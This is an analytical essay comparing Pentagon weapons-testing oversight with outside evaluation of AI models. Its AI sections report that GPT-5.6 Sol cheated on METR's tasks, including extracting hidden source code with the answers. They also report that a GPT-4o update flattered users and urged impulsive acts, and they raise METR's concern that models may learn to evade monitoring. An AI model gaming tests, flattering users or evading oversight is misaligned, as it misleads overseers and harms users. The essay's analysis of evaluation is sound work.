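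Developers can also influence a test less directly, through the analysts who advise the testing office. The ban on advisers applies to one weapon at a time, so a company that builds one aircraft can help the office judge another. The office has hired the defense contractor CACI and two nonprofit research organizations, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) and MITRE, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In December 2025 Congress gave the director explicit authority to use research centers of this kind. The amended law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, lists "support to program offices" among the tasks they may perform. The same center could therefore help both the director, who judges a weapon, and the program office, which wants it to pass.

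The money for an operational test comes out of the weapon's own budget, so every extra trial leaves the program office less to spend on the weapon and gives it another reason to want a short test. The main protection against too little testing is the director's power to reject an underfunded plan.

### GAO's review of 13 weapons

In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the test office was getting in the way of reform. The panel thought the office demanded too much oversight and paperwork and kept contractors out of tests where the services needed them. The following year the Defense Department asked Congress to reduce the office's authority, but Congress did not agree. By 1997 the department had a new proposal to save time and money, and two senators asked GAO to find out what the office contributed. GAO studied the testing of 13 weapons.

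The office had pressed for more testing of eight of the 13 and more realistic testing of nine. In seven cases it improved how the service collected or analyzed data. In five it reached a different conclusion from the service's own testers, often a less favorable one.

Some of these changes uncovered serious faults. The office required soldiers to carry Javelin missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed part, which the Army replaced. For the C-17 transport plane, the office insisted on a mass parachute drop that the Air Force had wanted to postpone until after the production decision. The drop confirmed that turbulence behind planes flying close together could make parachutes collapse.

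The office also questioned how testers described their results. The Air Force's Joint STARS plane uses radar to watch vehicles on the ground. When hills blocked its view, Air Force testers wanted to record "nothing significant to report". The test office objected that the crew could not have seen anything.

Service testers often complained that the extra trials were unnecessary or unaffordable. Even so, nearly all the officials GAO interviewed in the services' test agencies wanted an independent office above them. They said it was easier to take positions the weapon's buyers disliked when that office separately agreed. This matters because the service testers do most of the testing and have to keep working with the buyers afterwards.

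GAO's review is good evidence that the office changed the tests, but weaker evidence that the office improved weapons in general, since GAO did not compare the 13 with similar weapons that the office did not oversee. GAO had also already taken a position, having testified against the cuts proposed in 1994. But its count leaves out any problem that a service fixed in advance because it expected the office to object, an effect GAO thought nobody could measure.

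The department approved full-rate production of three of the 13 weapons despite reports that they had not proved both effective and suitable. One was the M1A2 tank, whose turret moved without a command and whose machine gun sometimes fired by accident. The Army considered further tests unnecessary, but the office got them with the Secretary's help. The faults came back, the Army changed the design again, and a later test found the tank safe.

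### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The order also put the office's senior civil servants on leave and ended its contractor support within seven days. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

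Hegseth later explained the wider policy in a speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The idea is that waiting years for a weapon also puts troops in danger, so the Pentagon should accept more mistakes in buying. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back "might make some sense", although he valued the office's work on test plans. Greg Zacharias, once its chief scientist, predicted that the office would "unquestionably fail".

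The claim of redundancy is hard to judge without seeing the review. In August 2026, members of both armed services committees were still asking Hegseth for the analysis behind the cuts. They were also protesting the removal of the office's annual reports from its website.

Counts of the staff differ. The civilian posts that a GAO table lists by area add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The committee members' letter, which cites the same GAO report, puts the drop at 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, which explains part of the difference. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counts 94 staff before the order, including 82 civilians. On every count, the order removed well over half of the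 civilians.

Losing contractor support may have done as much damage. The office had relied on 100 to 200 contract staff, many of them from IDA. CBS News reported that IDA's president told employees the Pentagon was "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office. IDA also ran the database of test results, and GAO found in June 2026 that the stoppage had disrupted the office's access to this data for about two months.

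The office's action officers, who each follow a set of weapons, told GAO that they now had more programs to cover, some in unfamiliar fields. They had less secure space for classified work. The deputy directors had also lost the senior rank that had put them roughly level with a two-star general when they dealt with the services, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

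The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left because they had finished testing or because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, so the cuts do not explain the whole drop. The gap in oversight is clearer in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster buying route, where the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in February 2026. Action officers worried that the services might choose this route to avoid operational tests.

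GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. It did not identify a case where this had already happened. That is only mildly reassuring a year after the cuts, because weapons take years to reach the field and the office has fewer people looking for faults.

Congress strengthened the office in some ways and weakened it in others. The defense act of December 2025 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its duties. It also bars most cuts to several specialized testing programs until the end of September 2027, as Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* sets out. But the same act lets new software programs, and other programs the Secretary designates, avoid the usual operational test.

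On the new route, the director can see all the raw data and judge whether it is good enough, but cannot demand a particular test plan or approve one in advance. According to PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, the data can include results from the manufacturer's own tests, which the service must have a process for validating independently "if needed". For these programs, Congress has taken away the director's power to insist on a harder test and made the manufacturer's data a regular part of the evidence.

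### Outside tests of AI models

AI developers can influence tests through the same channels. In June 2026 the nonprofit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI decided what access to give. METR could use the final version of the model and a version without the usual guardrails. It could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI answered a questionnaire and told METR about incidents inside the company. This access was fairly generous, but METR had no power to demand any of it, unlike the Pentagon's director.

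METR used the model through OpenAI's API, an online connection to the company's computers. An evaluator with this kind of access has to trust the developer that the model being tested is the one it will release. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. METR had its own harness, which reduced its dependence on OpenAI. The AWACS testers similarly depended on the contractor's equipment to extract their data, though they could learn to operate it themselves.

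METR had to rely more heavily on OpenAI's information when its main test went wrong. It was trying to measure how long a software task Sol could complete, but the model cheated so often that METR did not consider any of the figures robust. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR still judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. That judgment may well have been right, but METR based it on the long-term trend in AI and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company under test.

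OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would look only for confidential material, and METR reported that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Parties who expect to work together again have some reason to honor an informal understanding, but this one would be most likely to fail if METR found something that threatened a release.

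Payment can also give a developer influence, because an evaluator that depends on developers' fees may worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addresses this by requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. The Pentagon instead pays for the test from the weapon's budget, but an official whose office is not funded from that budget decides whether the amount is enough.

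Time is harder to protect, because an AI developer can usually choose a release date whether or not an outside evaluator has finished, whereas the Pentagon has to wait for the director's report before it starts full-rate production. One way around this is to separate the evaluation from any release. METR did this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, spending a month assessing the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

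Evaluators can also disclose how their work changed during discussions with a developer. METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic report on the danger of models automating AI research. Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. By contrast, the public learned from GAO's auditors and from leaks to newspapers how the Army's evaluation of the Sergeant York had changed on its way up the chain of command.

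The military's rules on contractors would have to be adapted for AI. Section 4171 restricts contractors only in the operational test and leaves them free to run developmental tests. A similar rule for AI would preserve the useful testing that developers can do because they know their models better than anyone. Under an exception like the one for maintenance, a developer that runs its model on its own computers for customers could reasonably do the same during an independent test, while having no part in choosing the criteria or scoring the results.

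### Evaluators inside the company

In its post on Sol, METR argued that if later models appear to misbehave less, they may only have become better at evading the developer's monitoring. METR thought that the usual kind of pre-release test could not rule this out, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders lasting access similar to an employee's. These outsiders, called embedded assessors, would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.

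The next month Anthropic gave this access to six METR staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions, which it said would be narrow. Its other evaluators, including the consulting company Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

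| Evaluator | Source and extent of access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's test office | Law: any department records the director considers necessary | The Secretary can add comments but cannot change the report |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Agreement: the model through an API, its chain of thought, and answers to questions | OpenAI had to approve the post and could block conclusions based on non-public information |
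| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Agreement: access similar to an employee's for six people | Anthropic can redact but cannot veto |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, November 2026 | Agreement: access within a scope set for each assessor | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The newer agreements are a clear improvement on the terms for Sol, but developers can still redact a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

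The redactions may all have been justified, but they covered most of the best evidence, so it is hard to call them narrow. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Weapons reports contain secrets too, but the congressional defense committees get the same text as the Secretary. METR's arrangement with Anthropic gives no outside reader the unredacted text.

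Some critics think embedding evaluators achieves very little. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with connections like these would probably have to turn down the audit.

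Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the promise not to veto reports answers part of the criticism. The point about authority still holds, because METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it is assessing. Bank supervisors work for a regulator, so a bank cannot end their access when it dislikes what they find.

But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check. The Pentagon's test office cannot stop production either, but GAO found that it made tests more demanding and helped the services' own testers speak up. An embedded assessor might also help a developer's safety staff speak up, since their warnings would carry more weight if an outsider had seen the same evidence and was free to publish a conclusion.

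The number of staff may matter as much as the terms. The 2025 order did not change the director's legal right to see the Pentagon's records, but it left far fewer people to read them. METR's six staff at Anthropic have a similar problem, since they have to follow the work of a large company that trains and releases models every few months.

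## Deciding what counts as passing

An independent tester still needs a standard for judging the results. The Army asked whether the Sergeant York cut losses compared with the Vulcan, and the Pentagon's test office asked whether it protected the troops, so they reached different verdicts from the same trials. Whoever writes a pass criterion has to decide whether to judge the system by its specifications or by the outcome of a mission, whether to require an absolute level or a comparison with what users already have, and whether the criterion may change once testing has started.

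### Writing a pass criterion

A specification is easy to measure and enforce. The Army can write the field radio's 30-kilometer range into a contract, and if the radio falls short in a bench test, the manufacturer has to fix it. But a manufacturer can also design for the bench test, for example with an antenna that works well there but snaps when a soldier lies on it. The outcome of a mission, such as whether the company could call for help in time, is closer to what the Army cares about. It also depends on the terrain, the enemy and the crew, so the losing side can blame the conditions, as the Army did when helicopters hovered beyond the Sergeant York's range. A program office with a say in the scenario can also ask for a weak enemy.

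Comparing the new radio with the old one removes some of that argument, because rain and jamming hinder both. It also fits the decision, since soldiers will keep the old radio if they do not get the new one. The danger is that the old system may be a poor standard, as the Vulcan was for the Sergeant York. A new radio that delivers four messages in ten does twice as well as an old one that delivers two, but it would still fail an absolute requirement of nine in ten. However, someone has to set that requirement, and a program office that knows its prototype delivers eight in ten has a reason to argue for seven.

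Fixing the criterion before the test stops people from adjusting it to suit the result. When the Army's test agency left some of the Sergeant York's trials out of its analysis, it may have had good reasons, but outsiders could not tell whether the results had influenced the choice. A fixed criterion can be wrong from the start or go out of date, for example when the enemy buys a better jammer. It then makes sense to change it, provided that someone outside the program office has to agree and the old version stays on record.

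### The Army's headset

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) program measured suitability for years without deciding how much was enough. Microsoft built the system, a set of goggles that overlaid a compass, tactical information and the view from the soldier's weapon sight on the scene ahead, and had thermal and low-light sensors for fighting at night. The Army planned to buy 121,500 of them. It involved soldiers in the design and aimed to tie the program's success directly to whether they accepted the goggles.

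Testers surveyed soldiers after trials, asking among other things whether they would recommend the goggles, and Microsoft and the Army made changes in response. But the program never set a minimum level of acceptance, according to the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (DoD OIG, 2022). Army Futures Command, which works on modernization, sensibly took acceptance to mean a soldier doing the job "better and quicker" with the goggles, but nobody turned that into a number.

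The Army's acquisition chief defended this. He argued that soldiers had at first disliked night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses, and that their opinions also varied with fatigue, weather and attachment to familiar equipment. He thought a fixed, Army-wide measure would make it harder to tailor each program. DoD OIG replied that each program could set its own level. The Army's examples are a good reason not to cancel a weapon over one bad survey, but the auditors had the better argument, because a program could allow for early dislike by setting a low bar for the first trials and raising it later.

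In March 2022 an improved version of the headset met its requirement for the average time between failures serious enough to stop its use, so a program that looked only at reliability would have called it a success. The display was better in some units, but soldiers were no happier with the sensors or with their ability to spot the enemy.

The larger trial took place in May and June at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its existing equipment, and soldiers fired live ammunition with both, by day and by night. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* reports that the company was more successful in its missions with the existing equipment. On a range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such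 as nausea, headaches, eyestrain or neck strain. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that more than 80 percent of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in under three hours.

Results from a single company leave room for doubt, and its soldiers knew their old equipment far better than the headset, which might explain some of the slow shooting. But the Army had not agreed in advance how much allowance to make for unfamiliarity, so it had no principled way to argue that the headset was good enough despite doing worse than the old equipment.

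The test office, DOT&E, said it could not formally rule on whether this version, IVAS 1.0, was effective or suitable because the headset was not representative of the production model. The Army already had permission, granted in December 2020, to buy up to 10,000 headsets. In response to the trial, it planned to field 5,000 of version 1.0 with better reliability and 5,000 of version 1.1 with a better low-light sensor, while Microsoft redesigned the headset as version 1.2. DOT&E reported that by 2024 the Army planned no more operational tests of the first two versions but still meant to issue version 1.1 to selected units under a limited safety release.

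Version 1.2 was due for an operational assessment in April 2025. That February, Microsoft asked to transfer the contract to Anduril, a defense technology company. The Army agreed in April, canceled the assessment and decided not to test, produce or field any version of IVAS again, according to DOT&E. It started a successor program instead. The Army therefore never found out in an operational test whether the redesign had solved the problems.

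### Capability thresholds

AI developers set out their dangerous-capability thresholds in published safety frameworks. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company had to introduce stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), such as ASL-3. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank because it could not yet tell what later models would need.

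Such a threshold resembles a mission outcome because it concerns what someone could do with the model's help, but developers mostly have to infer this from quizzes and short exercises. Their incentives also differ from those in weapons testing. A contractor wants its product to score high, whereas a developer that would rather avoid costly safeguards benefits from a low score, which a halfhearted test will produce. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. According to its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

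Even a thorough test may not settle whether a model's risk is low or high. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. The company calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and has introduced safeguards as a precaution when a model seemed to be in it.

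In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the earlier safeguards as requirements for keeping risk acceptable. The new policy recommends safeguards for the whole industry at each threshold, and separately lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. Many of the company's own aims are now public goals on which it will grade itself.

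Anthropic's reasons were that the thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, that US policy had turned toward competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Firstpost reported that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

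The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments, but he later advocated for the changes inside the company. He thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better.

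Anthropic's candor is better than quietly defining the higher levels so that it could pass. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are racing ahead, because a company gives up little by pausing when they are not. A promise that can be dropped because of competition was therefore never going to do much. The new policy requires risk reports every three to six months and outside review of them in some circumstances. The public may learn more from these than from the old thresholds, but outsiders have less to hold the company to.

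The February rewrite was the largest of several changes:

| Date | Change to the policy | Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programs; split the threshold for automating AI research in two | Clarifies which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand | Minor revision |
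| February 2026 | Removed the commitment to pause; separated company plans from industry recommendations | More realistic commitments for one company |
| April 2026 | Specified that "doubling the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity | Clarification |
| May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Better tracks the threat of concern |

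The May 2025 change was small, but it narrowed a requirement in the same month that Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. The May 2026 change may matter more. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. That looks like a higher bar, so a model that reached the old threshold could fall below the new one. Anthropic may be right that the new wording describes the real danger better. By December 2026 the policy was on version 3.4, which had been in force since July (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can compare the versions on Anthropic's policy page, but the company writes the thresholds, tests its own models against them, and decides when to change them.

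Developers sometimes revise or interpret thresholds in ways that are inconvenient for them. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met this threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day, it told investors in a filing that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the filing rested on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Anthropic deserves some credit for not waiting until a finished model had clearly met the threshold, but outside testers cannot check a judgment about models that do not exist yet.

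### People with and without a model

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, much as the Army compared a company's performance with the new goggles and the old. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a large uplift trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that ran without safety classifiers.

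Participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the scorers did not know who had used AI. The main criterion, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Only nine people managed it, four of the 77 with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. The most suggestive difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. People with AI also tended to complete more steps of each task. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task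 about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, and it therefore deserves less weight than the result on the criterion they had fixed beforehand.

Frontier models already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, so a developer relying on those tests might have expected a much larger effect. In practice, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models' test scores differed from their usefulness in the laboratory in the same way that a radio's performance on a test bench differs from its performance in the rain.

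Even with a trial like this, somebody has to decide how much help is too much, such as whether it is acceptable for a model to make a dangerous task 1.4 times as likely to succeed. They should preferably decide before seeing the result. The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial as part of its work on biological risk and found that such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

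The baseline also has to be chosen carefully. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone, which shows the total effect of having a model. A developer might prefer to compare a new model with its predecessor, as Anthropic partly did for Claude Opus 5, because it can rely on earlier safety work if the difference is small. But if every model raised people's chances of success by 10 percent over the last one, no single release would look alarming, yet seven releases would almost double those chances. A comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, would show the cumulative increase.

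### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

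According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update got generally positive results in automated tests of the model's behavior and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, mostly worrying about its tone and style, but no launch test measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests of deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. OpenAI released the update because it gave the favorable results more weight than its testers' unease.

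Those numbers were less independent than they looked. OpenAI had trained this update partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it uses the same kind of feedback to judge a trial release. A model that learns to please users will tend to do well when users grade it. The IVAS program needed a minimum level of user approval, and a headset that makes soldiers sick is plainly unsuitable. But people may enjoy a chatbot that is bad for them, so user approval was part of the problem here.

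OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it and promised to add one. It also said it could now block a launch because of testers' impressions of a model's behavior, even when the metrics looked good. This is an improvement, because no list of criteria will cover every fault in advance. But it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever decides on the launch, and that person may be under pressure to release.

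### Defense standards and general-purpose models

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the problem starts with who sets the criteria. They say a society should first decide, through elected representatives and regulators, how much harm it will accept from a technology. Engineers should then estimate the risk and show that a system stays within the limit. They take this division from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed that the risk from nuclear power should stay below about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks. Engineers turn such limits into requirements for particular systems. The strictest level the paper gives allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

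AI companies, by contrast, promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying how likely or how large that would be. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" because it keeps the vocabulary of safety engineering but drops the numbers. They also object to general tests of ability. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use, not a "generic" vehicle. A model that solves puzzles well may still be unfit to pick out military targets. They also reject average human performance as a criterion, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do.

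The argument is strong for military use, which is their main worry. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the commercial models in four recent Pentagon contracts would probably not meet the usual defense thresholds for critical work. The military can specify how many errors it will tolerate once it gives a model a particular job, such as translating intercepted calls.

Unlike a radio, which carries messages, a general-purpose model has no single mission. People use ChatGPT to write code, plan meals and talk about their marriages. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that even in military systems, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components,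 partly because small changes in the input can change the output. But it still tells testers to get involved earlier and make sure that the requirements are testable.

Khlaaf and Myers West also somewhat overrate the standards they want to restore. Defense practice offers good methods for writing criteria, but programs have often avoided them. The Army spent years on a headset without deciding how many soldiers had to find it usable, and it judged the Sergeant York against a gun that everyone agreed was outdated.

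An AI model has no single mission, which is a good reason not to set one pass mark for the whole model, but parts of the system do have definite jobs, such as a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The classifier's developer could state in advance what share of such requests it may let through and how many harmless questions from biologists it may refuse. The share let through would mean less than a valve's failure rate because attackers keep looking for requests that work, so the developer would also have to state how skilled and persistent an attacker the classifier must withstand.

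## What to test, and when

A test result applies only to the version tested. Suppose 20 hand-built field radios do well in a trial. The factory then switches to a cheaper antenna connector that lets in water, and the radios that reach the troops fail in the first storm. The trial may have been fair, but it tested a different radio. The rule that test hardware must be production-representative exists to prevent this.

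The result also has to arrive before the decision that depends on it. If the Army learns about the leaky connector after signing for 10,000 radios, it can change only the repair budget. These two demands conflict because nobody can test a production radio until there is a production line, and low-rate production is a compromise between them.

### Concurrency and sunk costs

Concurrency, the overlap of development and production, can deliver equipment sooner. If development of the radio ends in year five and the factory needs two years to start up, the Army can have radios two years sooner by opening the factory in year three. The early radios must then be retrofitted to match the final design. Suppose a better connector costs $20 to fit at the factory and $300 to fit in a radio already overseas. With 3,000 radios in the field, starting early costs an extra $840,000, which may well be worth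 paying for two more years of working radios.

The harder problem is that production changes what the Army should do about a bad result. Suppose the whole program costs $100 million, and a test shows that the radios would be worth only $50 million to the Army. If the Army hasn't spent anything yet, it should cancel. If it has already spent $70 million, it should carry on, because another $30 million will buy radios worth $50 million. Nobody has to be stubborn or dishonest to make either decision, but a program office that fears a test has a reason to spend the money before the test.

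### Four weapons from the 1980s

GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985) reviewed five concurrent programs, including the Sergeant York, whose production options fell due on fixed dates. In all five, the services started production before finishing the operational tests they had planned. The dates for the other four were:

| Weapon | Production decision | Operational testing |
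|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that homes in on enemy radars | Limited, December 1980; full, spring 1983 | First report, July 1981; full evaluation, June 1983 |
| Air-launched cruise missile | April 1980 | Inconclusive at the time; went on for three more years |
| B-1B bomber | October 1981 | Began three years later |
| F/A-18 aircraft | Limited, April 1980; full (fighter version), June 1981 | First report, June 1981; full evaluation, July 1983 |

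Congress tried to slow HARM down. In its 1980 budget, the Navy asked for money to build 80 missiles, and the House Appropriations Committee refused, partly because it thought the Navy was trying to meet an artificial deadline. The next year the committee provided the money on condition that the Secretary of Defense first certify, from test results, that the missile was ready. The Secretary did so in December 1980, although the Navy's operational testers had done little more than monitor developmental firings. The Defense Department pointed out that 13 of those 18 firings had succeeded, which was some evidence that the missile worked but no substitute for operational testing.

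The cruise missile's tests came too early and used the wrong hardware. Four missiles crashed, the instruments on the test range performed poorly, and none of the missiles tested had the production configuration. The Air Force's test agency called the results on effectiveness inconclusive. The department approved production anyway because it feared a shortage of strategic weapons in the 1980s. Testers questioned the missile's navigation in 1979, and it was still an issue in 1983. The Air Force got access to airspace for more realistic flights only in 1984, two years after deploying the missile.

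The Defense Department accepted known risks with the B-1B. On the day President Reagan announced production, the department issued a study that rated the risk of supplying the bomber with parts as moderate to high. The Air Force would have to order spares before flight testing had settled the design, and some might be obsolete by the time they arrived.

In 1976 the Navy's testers predicted that the F/A-18 fighter program would go ahead "whether proper testing had been accomplished or not". The next year they warned that nobody should make a major purchase of a carrier aircraft without first testing it aboard a carrier. In 1981 the Secretary authorized full production of the F/A-18 without such a test. The Navy later had to pay for expensive retrofits to production aircraft.

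All four weapons served for decades, so early production did not ruin them. The department argued that the need was urgent, that delay would have cost money, and that it had mostly kept production slow until more results came in. GAO had once said that the cruise missile decision might have been prudent. Because GAO reviewed only concurrent programs, its report cannot show how much better the weapons would have been under a slower plan.

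The report gives stronger evidence about schedules. Three of the five programs planned to complete full operational testing before production, and none of the three did so. When a test was delayed, the production date usually stayed the same, so testing and production overlapped more than officials had approved. GAO proposed that a delay in testing should normally delay the production decision too.

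### The F-35

The F-35 fighter repeated the pattern on a much larger scale. Lockheed Martin started production in 2006, according to GAO (2025). By November 2012, according to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*, pilots had flown 34 percent of the planned development flights, and the program had verified 11.3 percent of the contract's 3,094 specifications. Lockheed delivered 30 production aircraft that year. The Pentagon planned to buy 289 aircraft for $57.8 billion before development flight testing ended.

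The tests then revealed faults in a design that was already in production. Structural parts cracked, and the hook that catches the wires on an aircraft carrier needed a redesign. In 2013 GAO reported a projected $1.7 billion of rework over ten years of production. Defense Update's *F-35 Costs Expected to Top Half a Trillion Through 2037* breaks this down into $900 million for the first four batches and about $827 million for the next six. In 2018 the Pentagon estimated $1.41 billion for the first 12 batches. These sums are small beside $57.8 billion, and on those figures alone, starting production early might look like a bargain.

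But the estimates leave out problems that the program chose not to fix. In 2008 Lockheed discovered that the aircraft's cooling system would need more air from the engine than planned. It asked for a change to the engine in 2013, but officials decided it was too late, saying they had finished designing and verifying the engine. The engines therefore wear out faster, and the cooling problem has added $38 billion to the program's estimated lifetime cost, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024). Given the officials' reason, concurrency was not the only cause, but leaving this one fault unfixed added more than 20 times the projected cost of all the rework.

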